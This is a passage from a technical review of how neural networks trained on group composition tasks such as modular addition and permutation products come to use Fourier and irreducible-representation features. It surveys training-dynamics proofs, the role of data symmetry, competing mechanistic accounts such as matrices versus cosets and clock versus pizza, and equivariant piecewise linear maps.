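for every element g except the identity, where χ(g) is the trace of the irrep's matrix for g. The symmetries of the square qualify. For the half turn, the three nontrivial irreps of dimension 1 contribute 1 each and the two-dimensional irrep contributes −5.66, so the sum is −2.66. The theorem therefore applies to the square with 22 neurons. The permutations of up to five objects also meet the condition. If it fails, each neuron still has one irrep, but some irreps may be missing.

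A network trained on the 120 permutations of five objects approached the predicted margin, and each neuron ended up in a single irrep. This network used squaring as its activation function and was trained with a penalty on the norm from the theorem. With ReLUs and the usual penalty on squared weights, neurons were less exactly sparse. For addition modulo 71, a typical neuron had about 90% of its power at a single frequency.

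The theorem identifies the best solution but does not show that gradient descent reaches it. An earlier result links the theorem to training by showing that the global minimum of the penalised loss approaches the maximum margin as the penalty shrinks to zero.

### What gradient descent does to a single neuron

*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the training process for every finite group. The network has the same form, with squaring and separate weights for the two inputs, plus a scaling factor for each neuron. Gradient descent first changes the directions of the unit vectors u, v and w while the scaling factors stay small and fixed. Then the directions stay fixed and only the scaling factors change.

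While the scores are small, the network assigns nearly equal probability to every answer. The cross-entropy loss then depends, to a good approximation, only on how far the right answer's score exceeds the average score. This is the quantity in step 2 of Morwani and colleagues' proof, so the neurons again separate. Each one climbs its own energy,

Ω = Σ_ρ d_ρ · trace( ŵ(ρ)† û(ρ) v̂(ρ) ),

where the sum runs over the nontrivial irreps. (He and colleagues define the Fourier transform with inverses, which reverses the order of û and v̂.) On a ring, this is the same sum of triple products as before.

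They prove that each neuron, starting from random weights, converges with probability 1 to a single irrep, together with its complex conjugate if that is a different irrep. The three remaining coefficient matrices have rank one, and each is proportional to the product of the other two, with conjugate transposes where needed. For a commutative group, this means the output phase equals the sum of the input phases, as the cosine calculation requires.

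The proof is difficult because the energy has many other points where its slope is zero. Suppose a neuron's squared weight is split equally between two frequencies. By symmetry, the gradient favors neither, and the energy is 0.71 of the maximum. At a 60 to 40 split, the energy is 0.72 of the maximum, and it keeps rising until one frequency has all the weight. The equal split is therefore a saddle point, and even the slightest imbalance grows. Two equal singular values within one irrep are unstable for the same reason, which is why the rank falls to one.

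He et al. show that the starting points from which a neuron converges to such a saddle form a set of zero volume. Some points with zero or negative energy need a separate argument. A neuron can reach these points only if u, v and w start with exactly equal magnitudes in every irrep, which also has probability zero.

The first-stage theorem assumes squaring, infinitesimal steps and the complete composition table. It also describes training on the approximate loss for unlimited time, but He and colleagues prove that training on the true loss follows nearly the same path only for a limited time, which is longer when the scaling factors are smaller. A proof for training on part of the table remains open.

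The squaring activation may be the least restrictive of these assumptions. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026), an earlier paper by He, Wang, Chen and Yang, reports that ReLU networks still added perfectly when their ReLUs were replaced with x², x⁴ or the absolute value. This suggests that only the even part of the nonlinearity matters.

In the second stage, if all neurons share one scaling factor and the right answer already has the highest score, the loss falls in inverse proportion to training time. He et al. prove that the right answer does have the highest score for very wide networks on commutative groups with an odd number of elements. Their proof uses the same weights for both inputs, which builds in the rule that a + b = b + a but also means that the terms in 2a and 2b no longer cancel. For 3 + 5 modulo 7, the correct answer 1 gets a score of 2, but 6 (3 +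 3) and 3 (5 + 5) each get a score of 1.

For non-commutative groups, the evidence that the right answer ranks first is experimental. In an experiment by He and colleagues, a network trained on a group of 21 elements, with three irreps of dimension 1 and two of dimension 3, reached perfect accuracy. Each of the 20 neurons they display used one irrep and its conjugate, and the second singular value of the coefficient matrices became negligible.

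The irrep a neuron learns depends mainly on its random initialization. When the phases are aligned and the magnitudes matched at initialization, the frequency with the largest initial coefficient comes to dominate. On non-commutative groups, more neurons learn high-dimensional irreps, although low-dimensional ones allow a higher energy. Random initialization favours high-dimensional irreps because they have more coordinates. For the group of 24 permutations of four objects, a 3-dimensional irrep has on average 9/24 of the initial squared weight, and a 1-dimensional irrep has 1/24.

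### One irrep at a time

The network as a whole can learn its irreps one after another. In *Sequential Group Composition*, Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026) study two-layer networks that compose k group elements and start from vanishingly small weights. They use squared error and a degree-k polynomial nonlinearity. They also generalize the encoding that uses lists of 0s and a single 1. A fixed vector x represents one group element, and transformed copies of x represent the others. On a ring, for instance, the code for 3 is x shifted by three places.

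Training then alternates between two phases. At first all neurons are nearly silent, and each slowly turns towards the direction that would reduce the remaining error most. The neurons that have found the best direction then grow quickly, the loss drops, and the search resumes on the error that is left. The next irrep is the one with the highest value of

‖x̂(ρ)‖^(k+1) / (C·d_ρ)^((k−1)/2),

where ‖x̂(ρ)‖ is the largest singular value of the encoding's coefficient, and C is 1 for a real irrep and 2 otherwise. The proof assumes that neurons stay in their irrep while they grow. Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues observed this approximately in experiments, more clearly when the initial weights were smaller.

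In the simplest demonstration, Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025, *Alternating Gradient Flows*) trained a network on addition modulo 20, using an encoding made of three waves with coefficients of 10 at frequency 1, 5 at frequency 3 and 2.5 at frequency 5. The formula gives each frequency a score eight times as high as the next, and the network learned the task in steps, one wave at a time.

If the encoding is a single 1 among 0s, every coefficient has the same size, so only the dimension of the irrep matters. For the six symmetries of a triangle, the two-dimensional irrep scores 0.71 times as high as the nontrivial one-dimensional irrep when the network composes two elements, and 0.25 times as high when it composes five. In the experiments, the network learned the one-dimensional irrep first, and its lead grew with the number of elements composed. This is compatible with He and colleagues'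 finding about high-dimensional irreps, which concerns the share of neurons rather than the order of learning. Their finding also assumes a different loss and starting scale.

Other nonlinearities gave similar results on cyclic groups if they contained the right power, which is the square when there are two elements to compose. In that case, networks with ReLU or GELU learned frequencies in a similar order to the squaring network. With tanh, which has no squared term near zero, several frequencies emerged more or less together.

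Composing many elements in one step takes many neurons. The construction for addition modulo 7 needs 18 neurons for two numbers and 672 for six. A recurrent network can avoid this growth by adding one number at a time. Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues trained such networks on products of two cyclic groups. The networks again learned irreps one at a time, and the weights that carry information between steps mostly connected neurons with the same irrep. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) also reports sparse frequencies and low rank in recurrent networks trained on modular addition. Sharing weights across time steps does not make these networks equivariant to shifts of the numbers.

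### The data supply the symmetry

These results show that Fourier components can arise without weight sharing, but not that they can arise without symmetry, because the task itself is symmetric. Adding 1 to a and subtracting 1 from b leaves the answer unchanged, and adding 1 to a alone increases the answer by 1. Both changes map the complete addition table to itself, so the networks in the theorems in effect train on fully augmented data. The results therefore fit the view, which Chen and Zhu support for linear networks, that an unconstrained network can get from data what an equivariant network has by design.

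Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, trace the frequencies to the data. For each a, they tabulate how often b and the answer c occur together. In the complete table, this gives a matrix with 1/p wherever c = a + b and 0 elsewhere, which is a shift by a places. All the shifts have the same eigenvectors, the Fourier components. When the weights are small, the leading terms of the gradient depend on the data through these matrices, so each nonzero frequency evolves separately. The derivation does not assume that frequencies are relevant. Wang and colleagues also applied the method to XOR, which has different symmetries, and observed the components it predicted.

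Training can still produce periodic neurons when the table is incomplete and therefore lacks the exact symmetry. In *Grokking Modular Polynomials* (2024), a network learned to add four numbers modulo 11 from half of the possible inputs, and its neurons became periodic. Wang and colleagues explain this by treating missing and mislabelled examples as noise. If a fraction α of the labels is random, the systematic part of the gradient has the same form as for the complete table but is 1 − α times as strong. The remaining error averages to zero over random choices of the training set.

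They tested this on 80% of the table, with random labels on a tenth of the training examples. The outcome depended on weight decay, which pulls every weight towards zero at each step:

- Without weight decay, the network memorised all its examples, including the mislabelled ones, and failed on new sums.
- At 0.0001, it learned the rule and also memorised the random labels.
- At 0.0005, it learned the rule and ignored the random labels.
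- At 0.001, it did not learn the task.

Most neurons shrank to nothing, and those that grew had sparse spectra. Wang and colleagues found that nearly all of this growth came from correctly labelled examples. This is good evidence that the symmetric part of the data produces the sparse neurons, because the correctly and incorrectly labelled examples were in the same training run. But symmetric data alone were not enough, since the network trained on the same examples without weight decay learned no general rule.

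The network must also be able to change its features. *Why Do You Grok?* (Mohamadi and colleagues, 2024) proves that models with a fixed kernel, which include very wide networks in the regime described earlier, need a constant fraction of the addition table to generalise. The paper attributes this to the task's permutation symmetry. A network that leaves this regime can generalise from a much smaller fraction.

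The symmetry of the task does not determine how many frequencies the whole network uses. Morwani and colleagues' theorem predicts that it uses all of them, and *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm* reports that one-layer fully connected networks do use about p/2. Transformers use far fewer on the same task. Abbott and Machta's *Sparse spectra in learned representations of symmetries* reports that some much simpler networks also use only a few of the frequencies. The data can therefore explain why a neuron has a single frequency, but the number of frequencies across the network must depend on the architecture or the details of training.

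### Breaking the symmetry of the data

*Controlling Grokking with Nonlinearity and Data Symmetry* (2024) directly tested the effect of symmetry in the training data by removing it. For addition modulo 53, it kept only the sums i + j with j ≥ i, which removes the symmetry under swapping i and j and the symmetry under adding 1 to i and subtracting 1 from j. A network trained on half of the remaining pairs reached at most 85% test accuracy.

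Much of this loss came from having fewer examples. Raising the modulus to 75 restored the original number of pairs and substantially improved accuracy, though not to 100%. Training on 80% of the pairs instead of 50% allowed the network to generalise modulo 53. So a network can learn addition from clearly asymmetric data, but it seems to need more of it.

Symmetry in the training set can even prevent generalisation, at least for recursive feature machines, which are not neural networks. *Emergence in non-neural models* (Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues, 2024) studied these machines, which predict from the similarity between inputs. The method fits the training data exactly, measures which input directions affect its predictions most, rescales the inputs accordingly and repeats. On addition modulo 61, test accuracy stayed near zero for the first eight rounds and then rose sharply to 100%.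 The method does not use gradient descent, so neither grokking nor the structured features that the machine learns require gradient descent.

Tomàs, Mallinar and Belkin (2026), in *Breaking Data Symmetry is Needed For Generalization in Feature Learning Kernels*, trained the same kind of machine on every sum modulo 61 except the 61 doubles, such as 4 + 4. Swapping a and b leaves this training set unchanged, and the machine got every double wrong. Removing one more example at random broke the symmetry and raised test accuracy to 98%. In a similar experiment modulo 53, removing examples in mirrored pairs, such as 2 + 5 and 5 + 2, left accuracy near zero no matter how many pairs were removed.

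The 98% figure is for one type of similarity measure. With another, accuracy was 62% after 100 random removals and 91% after 200. Tomàs and colleagues did not prove why the symmetric sets fail, and the result may not carry over to neural networks. The finding does not conflict with the theorems about complete tables, but it shows that a partial training set with more symmetry is not always a better substitute for the whole table.

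### Building the symmetry in

Building some of the task's symmetry into a network can make it learn faster. Yildirim (2026), in *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking*, trained transformers on 30% of the addition table modulo 113 and forced the attention to weight all tokens equally, so the network had to treat a + b and b + a alike. With this constraint, the grokking delay disappeared, and every run with standard normalisation reached 100% test accuracy at some point during training. Transformers without the constraint could also learn the task, but more slowly.

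A separate constraint, which kept all internal vectors at length 1, also removed the delay for addition. But it did not suit permutations of five objects, where order matters. On that task, the networks fitted the training data but did not generalise in any run.

Mallinar and colleagues found that the features their machines learned consisted largely of circulant blocks, in which each row is the previous row shifted by one place. Multiplying by such a block is a convolution on the ring. They then partly built in the shifts by transforming the inputs with random circulant matrices in place of learned features. With these inputs, ordinary kernel machines learned modular arithmetic easily, and neural networks needed much less training. A random circulant matrix generally contains every frequency, so the benefit came from the shift structure and not from a choice of a few frequencies.

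Unconstrained networks can also learn the full symmetry. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that networks trained to compose permutations became approximately equivariant in each input, although researchers disagree about the algorithm such networks use. For addition, exact equivariance in both inputs would mean that shifting a or b by one place shifts all the scores by one place, so the score of c would have to be F(c − a − b), where F is a list of p numbers.

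This makes a comparison with a fully equivariant network very uneven. Such a network gets every sum right as soon as F is largest at 0, which it can learn from a single example, whereas the unconstrained network has to learn the shifts from many examples. The constraint also lets F contain any mixture of frequencies. A single cosine and a spike at 0, which contains every frequency, both give correct sums.

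## Does a sparse spectrum explain the computation?

A network can add correctly with one frequency or with all of them, so a list of frequencies does not by itself explain how the network adds. The list is still useful because it is short enough to write down, and a researcher can check each one and then remove frequencies one at a time to see what changes.

*A Toy Model of Universality*, by Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, gives a good example, a network that composes two permutations of five objects. The network scores each of the 120 possible answers, and two of the group's seven irreps account for 84.8% of the variance in these scores. One is the sign irrep, which assigns +1 to half of the permutations and −1 to the other half. The other is the standard irrep, which assigns each permutation a 4×4 matrix. The table gives the network's loss after Chughtai and colleagues removed the components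 for these irreps from the scores. Random guessing would give a loss of about 4.8.

| Components removed | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.000002 |
| Sign irrep | 0.0006 |
| Standard irrep | 7.23 |
| Both | 7.60 |

Keeping only these two components lowered the loss by 70%. The list therefore identifies what the network's answers depend on, mainly the standard irrep, but doesn't explain how the network computes the scores. Anyone who can compose permutations can already predict the network's answers, so an explanation should also describe how its parts combine. That description should hold up in tests where researchers alter the parts, and it should come with a limit on how much it leaves out.

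### The same frequencies can add or subtract

For a linear network, the sizes and phases of the Fourier coefficients determine the output on every input. In a nonlinear network, the spectrum describes only the individual components, and the output also depends on how the network combines them.

Consider again the four squaring neurons that together compute 4 cos ω(a + b). If we reverse the output signs of the two neurons that use sines, the total becomes

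(cos ωa + cos ωb)² − (cos ωa − cos ωb)² + (sin ωa + sin ωb)² − (sin ωa − sin ωb)² = 4 cos ω(a − b).

The network now subtracts, even though its weights have the same frequencies and sizes as before and only some phases have changed. He and colleagues supply the missing information about phases for two-layer squaring networks. They prove that each neuron's output coefficient matches the product of its input coefficients and that, on commutative groups, the phases are spread evenly across neurons. This spread makes many of the unwanted terms cancel.

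Replacing the network with linear approximations does not avoid the problem. Lawrence and colleagues used such approximations only to measure sparsity, and warned that interpreting a network's outputs through them can produce misleading or fragile maps of which features matter. Suppose a network outputs |x₁ − x₂|. Near the input (3, 1) its linear approximation is x₁ − x₂, and near (1, 3) it is x₂ − x₁. The Fourier coefficients of the two approximations have equal size, so averaging the coefficients' norms gives a sensible measure of sparsity. But neither approximation shows that the output is a distance, and the average of the two functions is zero everywhere.

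### Short in one description, long in the other

A short spectrum also has a drawback, because Meshulam's uncertainty theorem implies that a function with few or low-rank Fourier coefficients must be nonzero on many group elements. For example, a regular 30-sided polygon has 60 symmetries, and a function on them whose only nonzero Fourier coefficient is a rank-one matrix in a two-dimensional irrep must be nonzero on at least 30.

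Most such functions are nonzero on more than 30 elements. For example, one irrep assigns each symmetry the 2×2 matrix that rotates or reflects the plane accordingly. If only the top-left entry of its coefficient is nonzero, the function is proportional to cos(12° × k), where k runs from 0 to 29 once for the rotations and once for the reflections. None of these angles is 90° or 270°, so all 60 values are nonzero. Other choices can produce some zeros, but a real-valued function with one such coefficient is always nonzero on at least 40 elements. Only complex-valued functions can be nonzero on as few as 30.

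Whether a function is easier to understand from its values or its coefficients depends on the function. For a reader who knows some trigonometry, the cosine is much easier to grasp from its single coefficient than from a list of 60 values. But the function that equals 1 on "do nothing" and 0 on every other symmetry is easier to describe by its values, because its coefficient is an identity matrix in each of the 18 irreps.

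Some functions are short in both descriptions. One equals 1 on the 30 rotations and 0 on the reflections, and it has two nonzero coefficients, both in one-dimensional irreps. Another equals 1 on the 24 of the 120 permutations of five objects that move object 5 to place 1, and 0 on the rest. Its only nonzero coefficients are a single number in the trivial irrep and a rank-one matrix in the standard irrep. Meshulam's theorem requires the number of nonzero values, times the sum of dimension times rank over the irreps, to be at least 120, and this function meets the bound exactly, since 24 × (1 + 4) = 120. One can describe such a function as a set of permutations or as a pair of Fourier components, which led to a dispute about what permutation networks compute.

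### Matrices or cosets?

The network receives two permutations, x and y, and must compute xy, the result of applying y and then x. Chughtai and colleagues concluded that it does this by multiplying matrices. On their account, the first layer looks up the matrices ρ(x) and ρ(y), and the hidden layer multiplies them to get ρ(xy). The output layer then scores each candidate z by the trace of ρ(xy)ρ(z)⁻¹, which is largest when z = xy. For addition on a ring, this reduces to the cosine rule.

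Of the 128 neurons in the hidden layer, 119 used only the standard irrep, seven used only the sign irrep and two were inactive. In the standard neurons, the entries of ρ(xy) accounted for 11% of the variance in activity, compared with 77% for the entries of ρ(x) and ρ(y). But removing the ρ(xy) part raised the loss to 7.55, while removing the ρ(x) and ρ(y) part had no effect.

The team repeated the analysis on seven groups, with two architectures and four training runs of each. The fit was sometimes worse. In transformers trained on addition modulo 118, keeping only the components the account predicts raised the average loss from about 0.0000002 to 0.26.

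Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained the same kind of network and concluded instead that the neurons respond to cosets. A subgroup is a part of a group that is itself a group, such as the 24 permutations that leave object 5 in place. Composing every member of a subgroup with one fixed element of the group gives a coset, such as the 24 permutations that move object 5 to place 1.

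In one of their examples, restated here, y moves object 5 to place m, and x moves whatever is in place k to place 1. Then xy moves object 5 to place 1 exactly when k = m. A neuron receives 6 − 2k from x and 2m − 6 from y, which add up to 2(m − k). If the sum is positive, the ReLU passes it on as evidence that object 5 does not end up in place 1. If the sum is negative, the ReLU outputs zero, so a second neuron with the opposite signs has to cover that case. Together the two neurons output 2|m − k|, which is zero only when object 5 ends up in place 1. The 25 combinations of an object and a place are enough to identify any of the 120 permutations.

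In 128 networks trained on five objects and 100 trained on six, over 99% of neurons varied less within the cosets of some subgroup than across the whole group. For most of these neurons, the variation within cosets was almost zero. Removing the neurons that did not fit the pattern left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 networks, and the other two still reached 98% and 99%. Stander and colleagues then altered the networks in ways whose effects they could predict from their account. The table gives the average accuracy over the 128 networks.

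| Change | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 99.99% |
| Swap the embeddings of x and y | 1% |
| Reverse the sign of one input's contribution | 0% |
| Reverse both signs | 100% |
| Replace the ReLU with the absolute value | 100% |

The last change also reduced the average loss from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³. The matrix account does not predict this improvement, but the coset account explains it, because one neuron with the absolute value can replace two.

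Stander and colleagues also argued that most of the evidence for matrix multiplication fits cosets equally well. The trace of a permutation's matrix in the standard irrep is the number of objects it leaves in place, minus one. The trace score of a candidate z is therefore the number of objects that z and xy send to the same place, minus one. Counting the cosets that contain both z and xy gives the same number, so a correlation between the network's scores and the trace fits both accounts. They found no evidence that the hidden layer multiplies matrices, except in the sign irrep, where multiplying matrices means multiplying +1 and −1.

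### One circuit behind both accounts

Wu and colleagues found that both teams had described the individual weights correctly but had not explained how the neurons work together. The matrix account does not explain the ReLU step. The coset account requires a neuron's input to be zero whenever xy lies in a certain coset, but many choices of weights satisfy this, and some would also make the input nearly zero for many other products.

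The missing structure is a small set of vectors that the irrep's matrices permute. In the standard irrep, there can be five such vectors, evenly spaced in four dimensions, and the matrix of a permutation rearranges them the same way the permutation rearranges the objects. A complete circuit has a neuron for each of the 25 ordered pairs of vectors (sometimes several neurons together act as one), and all of them use the same additional vector a. In the standard irrep, a can be written as five numbers that add up to zero. The neuron in the example above belongs to a circuit with a = (4, 2, 0, −2, −4).

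Adding up the 25 neurons of that circuit gives a simple rule. To score a candidate z, undo y, apply z and then undo x. If z is correct, every object returns to its own place. In general, object m ends up in some place w(m), and the score is

8 − Σₘ |w(m) − m|.

The score is 8 minus the total distance by which the objects are out of place. Whatever x and y are, the correct answer scores 8 and no wrong answer scores more than 6. A candidate that leaves two neighbouring objects swapped scores 6, one that leaves the first and last swapped scores 0, and one that leaves the order reversed scores −4.

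This rule never multiplies matrices, but across the 120 possible outcomes its score has a correlation of 0.73 with the trace of the standard irrep. The two functions still differ, since the trace is 2 for every outcome that swaps two objects, while the score for those outcomes ranges from 0 to 6.

This account also explains why the networks learned another of the group's four-dimensional irreps much less often than the standard one. This puzzled Chughtai and colleagues because that irrep gives better performance for the same total weight. But its smallest set of vectors has ten members, so a complete circuit needs 100 neurons instead of 25.

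A defective circuit can have the same spectrum as a complete one. Suppose the 25 neurons used different versions of *a*. Every neuron would still have weights in the standard irrep that are constant on cosets, but the total score would no longer depend only on how far the objects are out of place. Wu and colleagues found this defect in some of their trained networks and missing pairs in others.

### Testing an explanation with a proof

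Wu and colleagues tested their account by using it to prove that a trained network is accurate. The simplest such proof runs the network on all 14,400 pairs of permutations. A good explanation should make a shorter proof possible:

1. Use the explanation to build an idealised network that follows the proposed rule exactly.
2. Find the gap between the correct answer's score and the highest wrong score in the idealised network. By symmetry the gap is the same for every pair, so one run of the network is enough.
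3. For each pair, calculate an upper limit on how far the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones.
4. Count the pairs for which the gap is larger than this limit. The real network must be right on all of them.

The resulting bound on accuracy is valid even if the explanation is wrong, but it then guarantees little or nothing, because the idealised network is far from the real one.

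They trained 100 networks on permutations of five objects. The proof guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of them and guaranteed nothing for about half. Inspection revealed defects like those described above in 45% of the networks. The average bound was 50.4% across all the networks and 91.7% when those with defects were excluded. Computing the bound took 0.75 seconds, compared with 2.20 seconds for checking every pair.

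All the networks that Wu and colleagues examined had neurons with a single irrep and weights concentrated on cosets. Their spectra were equally simple, but the team could explain only about half of the networks. This is the clearest evidence that a sparse spectrum is not enough to explain a computation.

A similar proof based on the coset account gave no guarantee for any of the 100 networks. This does not refute the coset account, because turning an informal explanation into a proof involves choices, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that theirs may have been too pessimistic. The proof for their own account also failed on many networks that composed permutations correctly.

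Altering a network can count strongly against an explanation if the results contradict its predictions, but results that match are weaker support. When Wu and colleagues repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network for which the coset account could not be true, the results pointed in the same direction as before. Proofs have the opposite weakness, since a tight bound strongly supports an explanation but a useless bound is only weak evidence against it. It therefore makes sense to use both.

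Proofs of accuracy also require a known correct answer for every input, which most practical tasks lack. The third step only compares the network with its idealised version, so in principle it could bound how far a network departs from a proposed description, even for those tasks.

### Clocks and pizzas

In the permutation dispute, researchers gave different accounts of similar networks. For modular addition, Zhong, Liu and colleagues argued in *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) that networks with the same kind of frequencies can use different algorithms. Both place the numbers around a circle, as on a clock face, but they differ in what they do next.

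The "clock" algorithm adds angles. On a twelve-hour clock, 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. Their sum is 390°, which is the same as 30°, the position of 1. Adding the angles requires multiplying the coordinates of the two points, and earlier work attributed this multiplication to the transformer's attention.

The "pizza" algorithm takes the midpoint between the two numbers. For 10 and 3, the midpoint lies in the direction 15°. For 6 and 7, which also add up to 1, it lies in the opposite direction, 195°, and farther from the centre. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network only has to find the right line. This requires absolute values, which ReLUs can easily provide, but no multiplication. The method's weakness is that opposite numbers always have their midpoint at the centre, so 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8 despite having a different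 sum.

For a single frequency ω, the two algorithms give a candidate c these scores:

- Clock: cos ω(a + b − c)
- Pizza: |cos(ω(a − b)/2)| · cos ω(a + b − c)

The extra factor is 0.97 for 6 + 7 but only 0.26 for 10 + 3, so the pizza algorithm separates right from wrong answers less clearly when the two numbers are far apart on the circle.

Zhong and colleagues trained transformers to add two numbers, a and b, modulo 59, some with trained attention and some with attention held constant. They compared two typical networks in detail on two measures. Gradient symmetry measures whether small changes to the representations of a and b have the same effect on an answer's score, as the pizza algorithm predicts. Distance irrelevance is near 0 if the correct answer's score depends mainly on a − b, and near 1 if it does not.

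| Measurement | Constant attention | Trained attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetry | 99% | 33% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with only three circles kept | 91.4% | 100% |

When single circles were isolated in the constant-attention network, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in its scores, but the clock formula with the same frequency still explained 75%. A formula can therefore explain most of the variance and still describe the wrong algorithm, so the size of the unexplained share matters.

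Zhong and colleagues found a sharp transition from pizza to clock as they gradually adjusted the strength of attention. They also found that many networks used neither. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that learned the task arranged the numbers in clean circles, and only 6% to 12% of the deeper ones did. Others arranged them along lines or more complicated curves, and nobody has worked out in detail how those networks add.

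### One algorithm or two?

Two papers from 2025 that share several authors argue that the clock and the pizza are not fundamentally different. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* presents both as versions of the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem implies that a number modulo 91 is determined by its remainders modulo 7 and 13. For example, if the remainders are 3 and 10, the number must be 10. Each remainder picks out a coset, and the answer is the only number in both cosets.

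A prime modulus has no such factors, but a neuron with one frequency can still do something similar. It is active on about half of the numbers, and these sit next to each other when all the numbers are arranged around a circle with a suitable step. The paper calls such a set an approximate coset. Several frequencies give several overlapping sets, and the correct answer is the number that fits all of them best. The paper proves that the number of frequencies needed grows only logarithmically with the modulus. By its formula, six random frequencies modulo 113 have at least a 90% chance of scoring the correct answer at least 0.6 above every other answer, where the maximum score is 6. This is consistent with the three to eight frequencies that Nanda's transformers used.

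One demanding test supports this account. Fully connected networks with up to four layers could still reach 100% accuracy after the input to every neuron was replaced with a fitted sum of sine waves. But the account is general because it leaves out how the weights compute each step, and clock and pizza circuits can differ greatly at that level, as the paper acknowledges.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, make the stronger claim that clocks do not occur in practice. They start from neurons whose input is

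cos(ωa + φ) + cos(ωb + ψ)

and prove that the phases determine the shape that a group of neurons with the same frequency traces out over all pairs (a, b). If φ = ψ in every neuron, the shape is a flat disc, as in the pizza algorithm. If the phases are independent, it is a torus, the surface of a ring, which needs four dimensions here. A list of frequencies is the same in both cases.

The theorem does not rule out clocks, because it assumes neurons whose inputs contain no term in a + b. The case against clocks comes from experiments. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues examined a network that Zhong and colleagues had published as an example of a clock. The inputs to a group of its neurons formed a disc, and two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of their variation. The team then recorded where neurons respond most strongly in 703 trained networks. On a scale where 0 means identical distributions,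 networks with constant and trained attention differed by about 0.02, and each differed by about 0.1 from fully connected networks that add the two representations directly. Only networks that received a and b side by side, without adding them, formed a torus.

This is strong evidence that the hidden layers of supposed clocks and pizzas receive nearly the same information, and that attention does not add the angles beforehand. It does not make the networks interchangeable, because gradients and final scores also depend on the attention and the later weights, and the two networks that Zhong and colleagues compared clearly differed in these respects.

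The difference matters for predicting what happens when part of a network is removed. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle of the constant-attention network, its accuracy fell to 32.8%, and it failed completely for certain values of a − b. After the same change, the trained-attention network's accuracy did not depend on a − b, a contrast nobody could have predicted from the frequencies alone.

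## What has been read out of trained equivariant networks

Most of the networks that researchers have analyzed on modular addition and permutations had no symmetry built in. In an equivariant network, some facts about the hidden layers hold whatever the weights are, so an interpreter knows them before examining the weights. The other facts depend on training, and few studies have examined trained equivariant networks closely.

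### How a ReLU mixes irreps

A linear equivariant layer cannot mix different irreps, so one can follow each irrep separately through a linear network. Nonlinearities disrupt this separation. In *Equivariant Neural Networks and Piecewise Linear Representation Theory*, Gibson, Tubbenhauer and Williamson (2024) worked out how much of it remains.

The ring of four is enough to show the pattern. Real signals contain frequencies 1 and 3 in equal amounts, so over the real numbers they form a single two-dimensional irrep. For a signal from each irrep, the table shows the ReLU's output and the sizes of that output's Fourier coefficients.

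| Signal | After the ReLU | Frequency 0 | Frequencies 1 and 3 | Frequency 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, −1, 1, −1) | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 0, −1, 0) | (1, 0, 0, 0) | ½ | ½ | ½ |

The ReLU produces some of frequency 2, the alternating pattern, from a wave at frequency 1, but it never produces frequency 1 from the alternating pattern. Shifting the alternating pattern by two places leaves it unchanged, so the same shift must leave the ReLU's output unchanged. That shift reverses the sign of a wave at frequency 1, so the output cannot contain one.

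Gibson and colleagues prove that the same reasoning covers every finite group and every piecewise linear map (one made of finitely many linear pieces, like the ReLU). A nonzero equivariant piecewise linear map from one irrep to another exists exactly when every group element that does nothing in the first irrep also does nothing in the second. The elements that do nothing in an irrep form a normal subgroup, so the group's normal subgroups determine which irreps can map to which. For the square, only the identity does nothing in the two-dimensional irrep, so that irrep can map to all the others. Each of the three nontrivial one-dimensional irreps can map only to itself and the trivial one.

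The ReLU can produce fewer frequencies than the theorem allows. On a ring of eight, a wave at frequency 1 produces frequencies 0, 2 and 4 as well as itself, but not frequency 3, although other piecewise linear maps could produce it. ReLU(x) = ½(x + |x|), and a shift halfway round the ring only reverses the wave's sign, so it leaves |x| unchanged and |x| contains only even frequencies. A ring whose size is an odd prime has no halfway shift, and there every nonzero frequency produces every other; the only remaining restriction is that a constant signal stays constant.

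Every irrep feeds into the trivial one, and an invariant classifier takes its answer from the trivial irrep, so the pattern does not allow an interpreter to discard any irrep in advance. Gibson and colleagues suggest that someone who wants a low-frequency function could ignore much of the network's high-frequency part, but their pattern describes each irrep by itself, and real signals contain several at once. For example, adding the alternating pattern to (1, 0, −1, 0) gives (2, −1, 0, −1), which the ReLU turns into (2, 0, 0, 0). This doubles the coefficient at frequency 1 from ½ to 1, even though the alternating pattern cannot create frequency 1 on its own.

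Gibson and colleagues present the decomposition as a possible tool for interpretation and do not apply it to a trained network.

### Continuous rotations

The pattern changes for groups that contain arbitrarily small rotations. Aiello (2026), in *Piecewise Linear Equivariant Maps for Compact Groups*, considers rotations of the plane and a piecewise linear equivariant map from an irrep that turns at the normal speed to one that turns twice as fast. Such a map has finitely many straight creases, where one linear piece meets the next, and rotating the input must carry these creases onto one another. Quarter turns can do this by swapping a horizontal crease with a vertical one, but arbitrarily small rotations would require infinitely many creases. The map therefore has no creases, so it is linear apart from a possible constant, and a linear equivariant map between different irreps is zero.

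Aiello proves that this holds for all connected compact groups, including rotations in three dimensions. Piecewise linear equivariant maps between their nontrivial irreps are linear, so they never connect different irreps. Even the length of a vector is excluded, because it is not piecewise linear.

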